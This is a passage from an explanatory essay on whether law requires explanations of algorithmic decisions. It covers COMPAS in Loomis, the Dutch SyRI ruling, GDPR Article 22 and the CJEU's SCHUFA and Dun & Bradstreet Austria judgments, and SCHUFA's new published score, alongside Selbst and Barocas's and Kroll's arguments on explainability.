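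If an explanation of the averaging had reached these people before the agency took their money, many could have cleared their names with a few payslips. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing began when the agency seized their money, and in 2022 that they could claim damages from the state for breaches of due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, long after people had lost their savings.

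### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis had less success challenging a secret formula in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied that, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

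In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis could see his COMPAS risk scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests, but not how the company had weighted the answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought this was enough, since he could correct the answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. Because the weighting was secret, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The state said it compared men with other men, while Loomis believed that being male counted against him. The court did not determine which account was right, but accepted the use of sex because it would make predictions more accurate.

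The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must include a warning to judges that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies suggest they may overstate the risk for minority offenders, that nobody has validated them for Wisconsin, and that the tool was not made for sentencing.

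These warnings are a poor substitute for the missing information. A judge who reads that the scores may overstate the risk for minority offenders does not know whether to treat an eight as a seven or a five. Requiring judges to give other reasons is more useful, because a defendant can answer those reasons on appeal. But a judge who has seen a high score may find the rest of the record more alarming, and then give an explanation that sincerely omits the score even though it had an influence.

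Loomis's sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which weighed heavily against the appeal. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017. In Houston, the school district also argued that its score was only one factor, but the judge did not believe it, given the district's targets for removing low scorers. Courts therefore seem to tolerate more secrecy when they think the score mattered less. Outsiders can't easily establish how much a score mattered, and officials have reason to understate it.

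### The Dutch fraud-detection system

The District Court of The Hague went further in February 2020. A Dutch system called SyRI combined many public bodies' data on subjects such as taxes, benefits, housing and debts to pick out people for fraud investigations. The government did not tell people that it had flagged them. It also kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt.

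Civil rights groups and two individuals brought the case, and they did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the law behind SyRI too opaque and too hard to check to justify such an intrusion. The authorities had used the system in poor neighbourhoods, and without knowing the model, the court could not tell whether they had kept the risk of discrimination under control. It held that the law had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

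The Dutch judges thus wanted a general explanation, mainly so that courts and the public could check the system. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin judges also worried about discrimination that they could not assess. They required that sentencing judges be warned about it, whereas the Dutch court held the state's secrecy against it.

### Will judges shape the technology?

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argued in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should help determine what kinds of explanation developers build. Judges can decide case by case how much explanation a dispute needs and who needs it, whereas a legislature has to write one rule for many systems. Developers who see what courts accept will have a reason to supply it.

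Judge Winmill specified what an Idaho notice should contain, down to the boxes on the form. He also observed in 2025 that, with more foresight, the state would have asked before choosing the tool whether its manual could be public. Other agencies can now ask suppliers the same question before signing a contract. But judges' demands have not always produced explanations. Houston stopped using SAS's scores, and the publisher of Idaho's tool withdrew rather than show its manual to participants. Those results may be good for the people concerned, but a developer could also conclude that it should sell to customers who are unlikely to be sued.

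Most of these disputes also concerned errors that a person could recognise once they saw the file or the formula. Houston's teachers could have recalculated their scores with the software and all the data, but rerunning a model that people can't interpret might show only that the computer had made no calculation error.

With language models, even an official's own reasons may be machine-written. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report from a brief description and several images. She said in a footnote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate. The footnote set no rule about such tools. But courts rely on these reports to learn why an officer used force, and ChatGPT had no information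 about this agent's reasons beyond what he typed.

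## Does European data protection law give a right to an explanation?

American due process binds only the state, so the judges in Houston, Idaho and Arkansas could not have used it to make a private bank explain a refusal. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, binds companies as well as public bodies. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it entitles people to an explanation of a decision or only to general information about a system. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, which decides what EU law means, ruled that people have a right to an explanation. The ruling covers only decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, and it leaves national courts to work out how much an organisation has to reveal.

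### What the articles require

Organisations must tell people about automated decisions when they collect data from the person (Article 13), when they get the data from someone else (Article 14), and when the person asks (Article 15). All three articles use the same wording, which requires the organisation to disclose that it makes such decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

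Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must offer safeguards, which include "at least" the person's right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

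The idea predates the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other decisions.

None of these GDPR articles contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons before the binding articles begin. Recital 71 lists the safeguards from Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The wording is unclear because "such assessment" could mean the computer's assessment or that of the human who intervenes.

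### Three readings of the same words

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, started the dispute in 2016 with a short paper for machine-learning researchers, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They argued that the new law would in effect create such a right. Their argument depended on the word "meaningful", since an organisation can hardly give meaningful information about the logic of a model that nobody understands. They thought the organisation would at least have to explain how the model's inputs relate to its predictions. People could then find out which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority. Goodman and Flaxman were mainly interested in the technical challenge and said little about how a court would derive the right from the law's articles.

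Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi considered the possible legal routes to such a right and rejected each of them. They objected to relying on recital 71 because recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice had held in 1989 that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In 2014 the European Parliament had voted for a version that put the explanation in the article, as part of a right to a human assessment, but the final law mentions it only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues inferred from this change that the lawmakers had deliberately kept it out of the binding text.

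Wachter and colleagues based their argument about Articles 13 and 14 on timing. An organisation has to provide the information these articles require around the time it obtains the data, usually before any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 lets people ask later, but it uses the same words, which Wachter and colleagues thought should have the same meaning. They added that "envisaged consequences" refers to what a decision may do, not why it was made. They concluded that the GDPR gives people a right to be informed about how a system works, but not to be given the reasons for their own result. They thought people ought to have that right, and accepted that courts might one day read it into the safeguards.

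In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles conceded that no single provision creates a right under that name, but argued that judges should read Articles 13 to 15 in light of their purpose. On their reading, information is meaningful only if it helps the person who receives it to use their other rights. Someone with no technical training who wants to contest a credit refusal needs to know what led to it, so a general description of credit scoring would not be enough.

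Selbst and Powles also doubted the distinction between general and individual explanations. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a complete account of the model determines each person's result. That is true, but it helps a refused applicant only if they can do the calculation. Their point about timing is stronger. When someone makes an Article 15 request after a refusal, the decision has already been made and the organisation can explain it, so the same wording can require different information at different times. Their argument also doesn't depend on the recital creating a right, because they used it only to interpret the word "meaningful", as the Court's 1989 ruling allows.

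Both sides had to accept the word "solely" in Article 22. If a bank employee makes the decision after looking at a score, the article may not apply, and the organisation may owe much less information. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a "token review" does not count as human involvement, so an employee who approves every recommendation makes no difference. It is harder to say how often an employee must disagree with the computer before the involvement is real. (The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation in its Article 86, which also covers some decisions that humans make.)

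### The score as the decision

In July 2018 TeamBank, a German lender, turned down an application for a 5,000-euro loan. According to the trade news site PPC Land, SCHUFA had sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". SCHUFA's older scores estimated the chance that a customer would pay as agreed, so this one implied that about one in seven similar customers would not. The applicant had no negative entries on file and had kept up mortgage payments.

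The applicant asked SCHUFA which data had produced the score and how much each item counted. SCHUFA sent its standard list of the types of data it uses and declined to reveal the calculation, which it regarded as a business secret. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, where SCHUFA is based, decided in June 2020 that this was enough. The applicant then sued the commissioner in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden.

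SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. Had this argument succeeded, the case would have ended early. The bank would have owed the applicant an explanation that it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed nothing. In October 2021, the Wiesbaden judges asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA.

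On 7 December 2023, the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. Credit bureaus therefore need to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the people they score can ask them directly about the logic involved. A bank can still argue that it did not rely strongly on a score, and outsiders would find that claim as hard to check as in the American cases.

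### A refusal over ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract. It based the refusal on an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which told the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which the Austrian judges thought did not explain her score. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since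 the judgment.

CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The company therefore seemed to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal, which is a serious failure of faithfulness.

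The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said CK should receive a list of the scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

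### What the Court decided

The Court first examined the wording and found that "meaningful" suggests different things in different languages. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness and the Romanian word emphasises relevance, while the German and English words can refer both to how valuable the information is and to how easy it is to understand. Selbst and Powles had made a similar comparison in 2017. The Court decided that these senses complement one another, so an organisation has to satisfy all of them.

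The Court then found that the main purpose of the information is to help people use the safeguards in Article 22, such as expressing their point of view and contesting the decision (paragraphs 55 and 56 of the judgment). They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. In paragraph 57, the Court cited recital 71 and concluded that Article 15 gives a "genuine right to an explanation". The explanation has to cover how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned.

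The Court's view is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The Court used the recital to interpret a binding article, which avoided the objection that a recital cannot create a right. It took the recital to mean an explanation of the automated decision, without discussing the Parliament's abandoned draft or the ambiguity of "such assessment". Wachter and colleagues had better evidence about what the lawmakers did with the word "explanation", but the Court gave more weight to whether the other rights would work without an explanation.

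The organisation must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court ruled that just sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people would not understand either. The organisation also cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complicated (paragraph 61).

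In paragraph 62 the Court suggested that one way to do this was to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed using such explanations, together with Chris Russell, soon after the two of them denied that the GDPR required any explanation of individual decisions.

The invented lender that gave an applicant 555 points, 45 too few for a loan, could use this method. It could tell the applicant that it would have granted the loan if they earned 62,500 euros instead of 40,000, or had lived at the same address for twelve years instead of three. Most people would find this more useful than the formula. But the lender decides which changes to mention, and it could leave out the criterion it would find most embarrassing to defend.

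The Court said only that the Vienna judges *could* find such information sufficient for a credit profile, so companies would be unwise to treat it as a guarantee. A list of hypothetical changes may also fail to show people which of their data the company used, which the Court requires the explanation to make clear. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that people must understand *how* the company used their data. The press release is not binding, but it would be difficult to explain the "procedure and principles" without covering this.

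The Court also dealt with CK's contradictory scores. If the company had never shown her the profile that it sent to the phone operator, she could demand it under her ordinary right to see her data. If the real result differed from the one she had received, the company would have to explain how it reached the real result, so even a clear explanation of a different calculation would be unlawful.

It is less clear how someone in CK's position would discover this. She knew that something was wrong because the phone operator had turned her down even though her credit was supposedly excellent. If the company had sent her a plausible but false account of a bad score, nothing in it would have shown her that it was false. The Vienna judges had asked whether she must be able to verify the explanation herself. The Court confirmed that she can check her own data, but did not adopt the expert's list as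 a minimum. This leaves her with less than the Houston teachers wanted, since nobody can recalculate a score from a short plain-language summary.

### Who gets to see a trade secret?

The expert's list would have included other people's scores, and Dun & Bradstreet regarded its method as a trade secret. The Court accepted that both kinds of information can deserve protection. But a company that wants to withhold such information has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

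Austria had a law that generally denied people access if it would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because such conflicts must be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide them in advance. According to the GDPR, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

The procedure resembles Citron and Pasquale's proposal to have a neutral expert inspect a secret score. The authority or court could also check whether the explanation matches the calculation, which the person usually cannot do. This depends on authorities having the staff and willingness to check. In the SCHUFA dispute, the Hessian commissioner had accepted the company's argument for secrecy, and the applicant needed more than five years to get a court to reject it.

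Counterfactual explanations can also reveal part of a secret formula. The invented lender's applicant has learned that another 22,500 euros of income would have had the same effect as another nine years at the address, so one year counts as much as 2,500 euros of income. With a few more such statements, a competitor could reconstruct the whole formula. A complicated model would be harder to copy this way, so the companies with the simplest and most understandable scores may have the strongest reason to object.

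### Back to the score of 85.96%

The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden applied these rulings on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan. It found that SCHUFA had violated the applicant's right to information. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one factor, alongside others such as income and existing debts. The judges still considered the score to fall under Article 22, because the bank requested one for every application and the scorecard was used only for this type of loan and drew on the bank's own record of defaults.

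SCHUFA had explained that people who apply for these loans are generally more likely to default. This might account for the scorecard's severity, but it did not explain why this applicant, with a clean record, did so badly on it. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must now:

- identify the data it used and say whether they included the applicant's neighbourhood
- rank the factors, starting with the one that affected the score most
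- describe how changes in the data would have altered the score
- explain why the data help to predict whether someone will repay
- explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk

This is much more specific than the judgment from Luxembourg. A ranking is especially useful because it makes it harder to hide the main reason among minor ones. The duty to explain why the data have predictive value also requires part of a justification, not just an account of what produced the score. SCHUFA could presumably meet this duty with statistics about other borrowers.

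SCHUFA may still keep secret its formula, the exact weights and the make-up of its comparison groups. The judges were not convinced that it needed to hide more, because it had already announced a new score that customers could calculate themselves.

The applicant had sued the data protection commissioner rather than SCHUFA, so the court ordered the commissioner to act and left the choice of measures to that office. The court allowed an appeal, either to the next administrative court or directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court. The ruling formally concerns only one German state's authority, but that authority supervises SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. Austrian courts have moved in the same direction. In May 2025, one of them gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the Court of Justice's standard, as Rijo reports.

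### The plan to rewrite Article 22

On the day of the Wiesbaden ruling, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions, and the proposal would have rewritten it to allow such decisions under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, both criticised the move away from a prohibition.

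Rewording the prohibition as a permission would not by itself have legalised anything, because the conditions were the same as the old exceptions. It could still have influenced judges, who tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The Commission's change to the contract exception was more important. At present, a lender whose staff could easily decide on loans may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for the contract. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that a human could have made the decision. The EU's data protection regulators wanted the changes to be clearer and legally sounder, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

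The Commission left the wording of Article 15 unchanged, so the right to an explanation would have survived, and might even have applied to more decisions as automation spread. But another part of the package could have weakened the right by letting organisations refuse requests, or charge for them, if people abused their right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A refused borrower usually wants an explanation in order to get the loan, and a company might have called that another purpose. The regulators warned against automatically treating such requests as abuse.

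EU governments, which negotiate in the Council, disliked much of this. Their first draft, in February 2026, dropped the change to Article 22, a decision that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A weaker version of the change returned in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the national delegations, the new draft kept the prohibition and its exceptions and moved the Commission's point about contracts into a recital. Under that recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it need not be fully automated. If that version became law, judges would again have to decide how far a recital can change the meaning of an article.

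In May, a further draft from the Council of the EU (2026) took the same approach. It also replaced the Commission's wording on abuse with a test of whether the organisation can demonstrate "an abusive intention". One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The test should rarely count against someone who only wants to contest a refusal.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides begin to negotiate a final text. In late November, LDH published a coalition's appeal to legislators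 not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). In December 2026 the original Article 22 therefore remains in force, and people turned down by a computer can rely on the same provisions as CK.

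## Why do Selbst and Barocas think explaining the model is not enough?

After the European rulings, a company has to tell someone like CK how it used her data. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the company had good grounds for judging her by that data. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that laws on explanation usually leave that question open.

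Selbst and Barocas argue that a good explanation of a model tells people its rules, and people then judge whether those rules are fair by asking whether they make intuitive sense. But companies use machine learning largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have thought of, and intuition is a poor guide to those. Selbst and Barocas conclude that developers should also have to explain why they built the model the way they did. Their argument is about private companies and leaves aside the constitutional duties of governments.

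### Rules that nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, lack of training and complexity. Selbst and Barocas point out that a bank without computers can also keep its rules secret, or use rules that only specialists understand. They think machine learning is different because its rules can be inscrutable, nonintuitive or both.

Selbst and Barocas use a modest test for whether a model is inscrutable, meaning that a person cannot grasp its rules. A model passes if someone can predict in their head what it will do with a given set of facts. The invented lender's formula passes because it uses only three facts, and each extra year at an address adds five points, whether it is the second or the twentieth.

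Real scorecards can be harder to follow. Selbst and Barocas cite one that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for up to about a year and a half, and 27 for up to about three and a half years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. A patient reader can still follow one table like this, but nobody could follow a model with hundreds of them, each changing the effect of the others.

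A nonintuitive rule may be easy to follow, but people can't find a sensible explanation for it. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The chief analytics officer of the company involved guessed that this was because such people make active choices.

A model can be inscrutable, nonintuitive or both. One that used hundreds of details about past loans and repayments might be inscrutable even though every detail was obviously relevant. The browser rule is nonintuitive, but anyone could apply it. A credit model that combined thousands of details from applicants' social media accounts would probably be both.

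Selbst and Barocas chose the word "nonintuitive" for rules that leave people with nothing to reason from. They would call a rule counterintuitive if it contradicted what people expect, and unintuitive if it were surprising but easy to understand once explained.

Selbst and Barocas doubt that decisions would be easier to understand if they were based on causes instead of correlations. Some critics see machine learning's reliance on correlations as the problem, and would allow only rules based on causes. But mood, sleep and food all affect what people do, and a careful experiment can find causes as odd as any correlation in a company's records. A causal model might make more reliable predictions and still make no more sense to an applicant who was refused.

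### What people want from an explanation

Selbst and Barocas find three reasons in the literature for wanting explanations, and describing the model serves some of them better than others.

One reason to explain a decision is respect for the person it affects. Kafka's *The Trial* is frightening because nobody tells the accused man what is going on, and it would be frightening even if he were guilty. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept a result they dislike more readily if the procedure treated them with respect. A description of the model can help show that respect, at least if people can understand it. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations have this value but set it aside because they think it gives lawmakers little guidance about what kind of explanation to require, or how much accuracy to give up for one.

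People also want to know what they can do to get a different result. Counterfactual explanations can tell them. The invented lender's applicant, for example, learns what income would have been enough. But the applicant has to accept the rule as it is. Selbst and Barocas object that this moves responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the rule to the people who have to work around it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations, conceded that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand more of its logic.

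Finally, people want to judge whether the decision rests on good grounds, so they need a description of those grounds. An account of one person's result often describes too little. It doesn't show a refused applicant whether the lender refuses women or black applicants more often than others, and a lender could honestly name a factor that happens to stand in for race. Selbst and Barocas find this weakness in the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse. But even with a complete description of the rules, people would still have to judge whether the rules are justified.

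### From "this is the rule" to "this rule is fair"

The best-known success of explaining a model is a study by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues. They examined a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Doctors could see at once that something was wrong. Asthma patients in the hospital's records had done better, but only because they watched their breathing, came in earlier and received more intensive treatment.

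Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead. Doctors know of no obvious connection between skin cancer and pneumonia, so they could not have dismissed the link as an error or explained it as a discovery. They could have read the model as easily as before, but they would not have known what to do about the link.

People can also accept an explanation too easily because it fits their intuition. In another famous case, researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on snow in the background. This makes immediate sense because wolves live in snowy places. But Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up; either version would have convinced them.

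Some legal scholars would therefore restrict the rules themselves. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by their taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group. Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is really detecting group membership unless the employer can explain why musical taste matters. Pauline Kim would likewise make a model illegal if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can explain the connection. Selbst and Barocas reply that some third, unknown characteristic might affect both musical taste and performance. Engineers tend to keep a strange rule unless it is obviously wrong, and Grimmelmann, Westreich and Kim would reject it unless it is obviously right, but neither group has a way of examining the rule itself.

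This is a good argument about whether a rule is valid, meaning that it predicts what it is supposed to predict. People are often wrong about that, and statistical tests can correct them. The argument is less convincing about fairness. Someone may accept that a browser predicts how long people stay in a job, have no idea why, and still be sure that an employer shouldn't turn people away because of it. Selbst and Barocas treat intuition as playing the same role in both cases, but a test on new data can't show that an intuition about fairness is wrong the way it can with an intuition about pneumonia.

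Their better reply is that banning strange rules can harm the people the ban is meant to protect. A lender might find that adding odd-looking data to its model lets it approve more applicants from a minority whose ordinary credit records are thin. If only familiar factors were allowed, the lender would have to go back to its old model and reject those applicants.

### Asking developers to show their work

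If people can't tell from a model's rules whether the rules are justified, Selbst and Barocas suggest asking how the rules came about. They want developers to document their initial aims and constraints, how these affected the model, and how people use its output.

A lender's aims affect what its model predicts. A lender that wants to avoid losses will predict who is likely to default, while one that wants the highest profit will predict how much it can earn from each applicant. Developers also choose which data to collect, how to treat unusual cases and how much to spend on people with little credit history. The finished model doesn't show which alternatives they rejected, or why.

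Lenders can also use the same prediction very differently. One might automatically refuse anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 50%. A credit union that knows its members might ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use the prediction to find people with few other options and charge them more than their risk warrants, and we could see what is wrong with that without examining the model.

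Selbst and Barocas illustrate the remedy with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender scores people using social media data, and journalists discover that it refuses black applicants more often. Selbst and Barocas expect that American courts applying discrimination law to credit would require the lender to show a business need for the practice. If its engineer can only answer that "the data says so", a court that insists on intuitive rules will find against the lender. With proper records, the engineer might show that the team had tested the model without social media data and found a larger racial gap, or that more obvious data would have worked equally well but cost too much to collect. A court could then weigh either answer, though Selbst and Barocas don't think either should automatically win, and they find the one about cost harder to judge.

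Developers could publish such records as impact statements, modelled on the environmental statements that American agencies have had to prepare since 1970. These describe the options an agency considered, including doing nothing, and the public can comment on a draft. Alternatively, developers could keep the records private until a regulator or a court asks for them. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance, and to consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains.

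Documenting how a model was built leads people to judge the team's conduct rather than the model's rules. A careful record can show that a team behaved reasonably, which is roughly what courts ask in negligence cases, but a reasonable team can still produce a rule that people think unfair. Selbst and Barocas say that some models will be hard to judge even with full documentation. They expect fewer such models as common mistakes become known and checking for them becomes standard practice.

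Selbst later doubted that companies would assess their own projects well. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he argued that regulators would have to rely on companies' good faith, because only the developers know a project well enough to assess it. Companies also want to make money and avoid liability, so they have reason to interpret the duty to suit themselves. He still thought assessments were worth having, since even imperfect records could help regulators learn how developers work and write better rules later.

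The imaginary lawsuit gives a good reason for his doubts. The plaintiffs can win by showing that the lender passed over an equally effective model that discriminated less. They would need a record of the models it rejected, and the lender's lawyers will know this when they advise engineers on what to write down.

### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA has published the rules for its new score, so the score offers a rough test of the argument. The previous score, from 2016, used about 250 data attributes, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Hesse's lower figure was for criteria, which may explain the difference. According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83% of people stay in the same score class under the new system, 9% move up and 8% move down.

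Some of the rules are surprising even though anyone can follow them. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people who have no credit card, but none to people whose first card is less than six months old. Applying for a card also affects another criterion. SCHUFA gives 117 points to someone with no inquiries or new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past twelve months, and 82 to someone with one. A person who takes out a first card therefore goes from

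24 + 117 = 141 points

to

0 + 82 = 82 points

and loses 59. When the card is a year old and the inquiry no longer counts, the total is 23 + 117 = 140, still one point less than before. The card then earns more each year until it is five years old and worth 59 points, and rises to 74 points after ten years and 81 after fifteen.

SCHUFA's justification is that a card shows the bank's trust in its customer, and that only time can show whether the customer deserves it. vzbv quotes a complaint from a consumer in Baden-Württemberg who disagreed: "The longer I live on credit, the better? Makes no sense." Both views are coherent. If the statistics had shown the opposite, SCHUFA could have said just as plausibly that people who manage without borrowing are careful with money.

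Other people in vzbv's report of June 2026 objected to losing points for behaviour they considered sensible. One person in Bavaria regularly compared prices and lost points for switching providers. SCHUFA gives 99 points for at most one inquiry from outside the banking sector in twelve months, and none for four or more. It counts several inquiries within 28 days as one. The shop or phone company decides whether to make an inquiry, so a customer who pays every bill on time can still lose points.

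A 22-year-old in Saxony complained that SCHUFA treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, a consumer advice centre thought younger people's complaints were only partly justified.

In Lower Saxony, a man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. He can see from the formula that none of the twelve criteria counts savings, but not whether SCHUFA tried to include them, lacks the data, or thinks collecting that data would be too intrusive. Selbst and Barocas want developers to write down constraints of this kind. SCHUFA has given a similar reason for one change. It says inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, compared with 40% of the old bank score, because people shop online and use comparison sites more.

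These complaints are good examples of people who knew a rule and still rejected it as a ground for judging them. They are weak evidence of anything more general, because the cases are hand-picked and people with disappointing scores have a reason to dislike any formula. Some of the people who complained also didn't understand the rules, even though they had been published. Some complained that their score had suddenly fallen, but the earlier figure was a basic score. SCHUFA says that it never gave companies the basic score and that the two scores aren't comparable.

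The complaints don't show that the criteria are unjustified either. Huertas reports SCHUFA's claim that the score still predicts well and that its corporate customers have confirmed this in tests. That would support the score as a whole, but it wouldn't show that each criterion is needed or that the score would be noticeably worse without the credit card rule. To find that out, someone would have to compare the two versions and see who gains and who loses. vzbv wants legislators to work out how to guarantee the quality of scoring models and how to stop criteria unrelated to paying bills from unfairly disadvantaging people.

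SCHUFA's rules are also less strange than the ones that worried Selbst and Barocas most. People had plenty of intuitions about credit cards and moving house, and these conflicted with SCHUFA's rules. The case therefore supports the claim that describing a rule doesn't justify it, but it provides little evidence of how people would judge a pattern that nobody can think of any reason for.

Many decisions in Germany don't depend on the published rules yet. In March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores were using the new one. SCHUFA expected the share to reach around half by the end of the year, and has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch. Someone who adds up all twelve criteria may therefore get a score that the lender never looked at.

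### Is inscrutability a fallacy?

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that some systems are beyond understanding. Kroll argues that people build software for a purpose and have to decide that it is good enough to use. Others can examine their reasons for that decision even if nobody can trace every calculation. If there were no good reasons, Kroll would call the result malpractice. Aircraft also contain very complex systems, yet their makers can give strong guarantees of safety.

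Kroll thinks outsiders can't understand a system mainly because the people in charge have chosen to build or run it that way. He opposes an individual right to an explanation as a remedy because it would do nothing about the imbalance of power between those people and outsiders, and because explaining decisions one at a time wouldn't reveal how a system treats different groups.

This contradicts Selbst and Barocas less than it seems to. They call a model inscrutable if people can't predict its results in their heads, and Kroll doesn't claim that people can. He also wants much the same remedy, with developers recording their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking the system adequate. His more useful point is that a company that chose a complicated model is responsible for it and shouldn't be able to use that complexity as an excuse. The Court of Justice later rejected that excuse from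 companies that owe people an explanation.

Kroll disagrees with Selbst and Barocas about odd correlations. He imagines a model that takes into account how well borrowers dress, because good clothes correlate with higher incomes. He would reject it, since dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy and a model should be hard to manipulate. Selbst and Barocas would first want to know why the developers used clothing and what else they had tried. Kroll's test is clearer, but a strict version would exclude many criteria. Staying at the same address presumably doesn't make people pay their bills either, so SCHUFA would have to show what that criterion measures or stop using it.

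### Explanations for the people who make the rules

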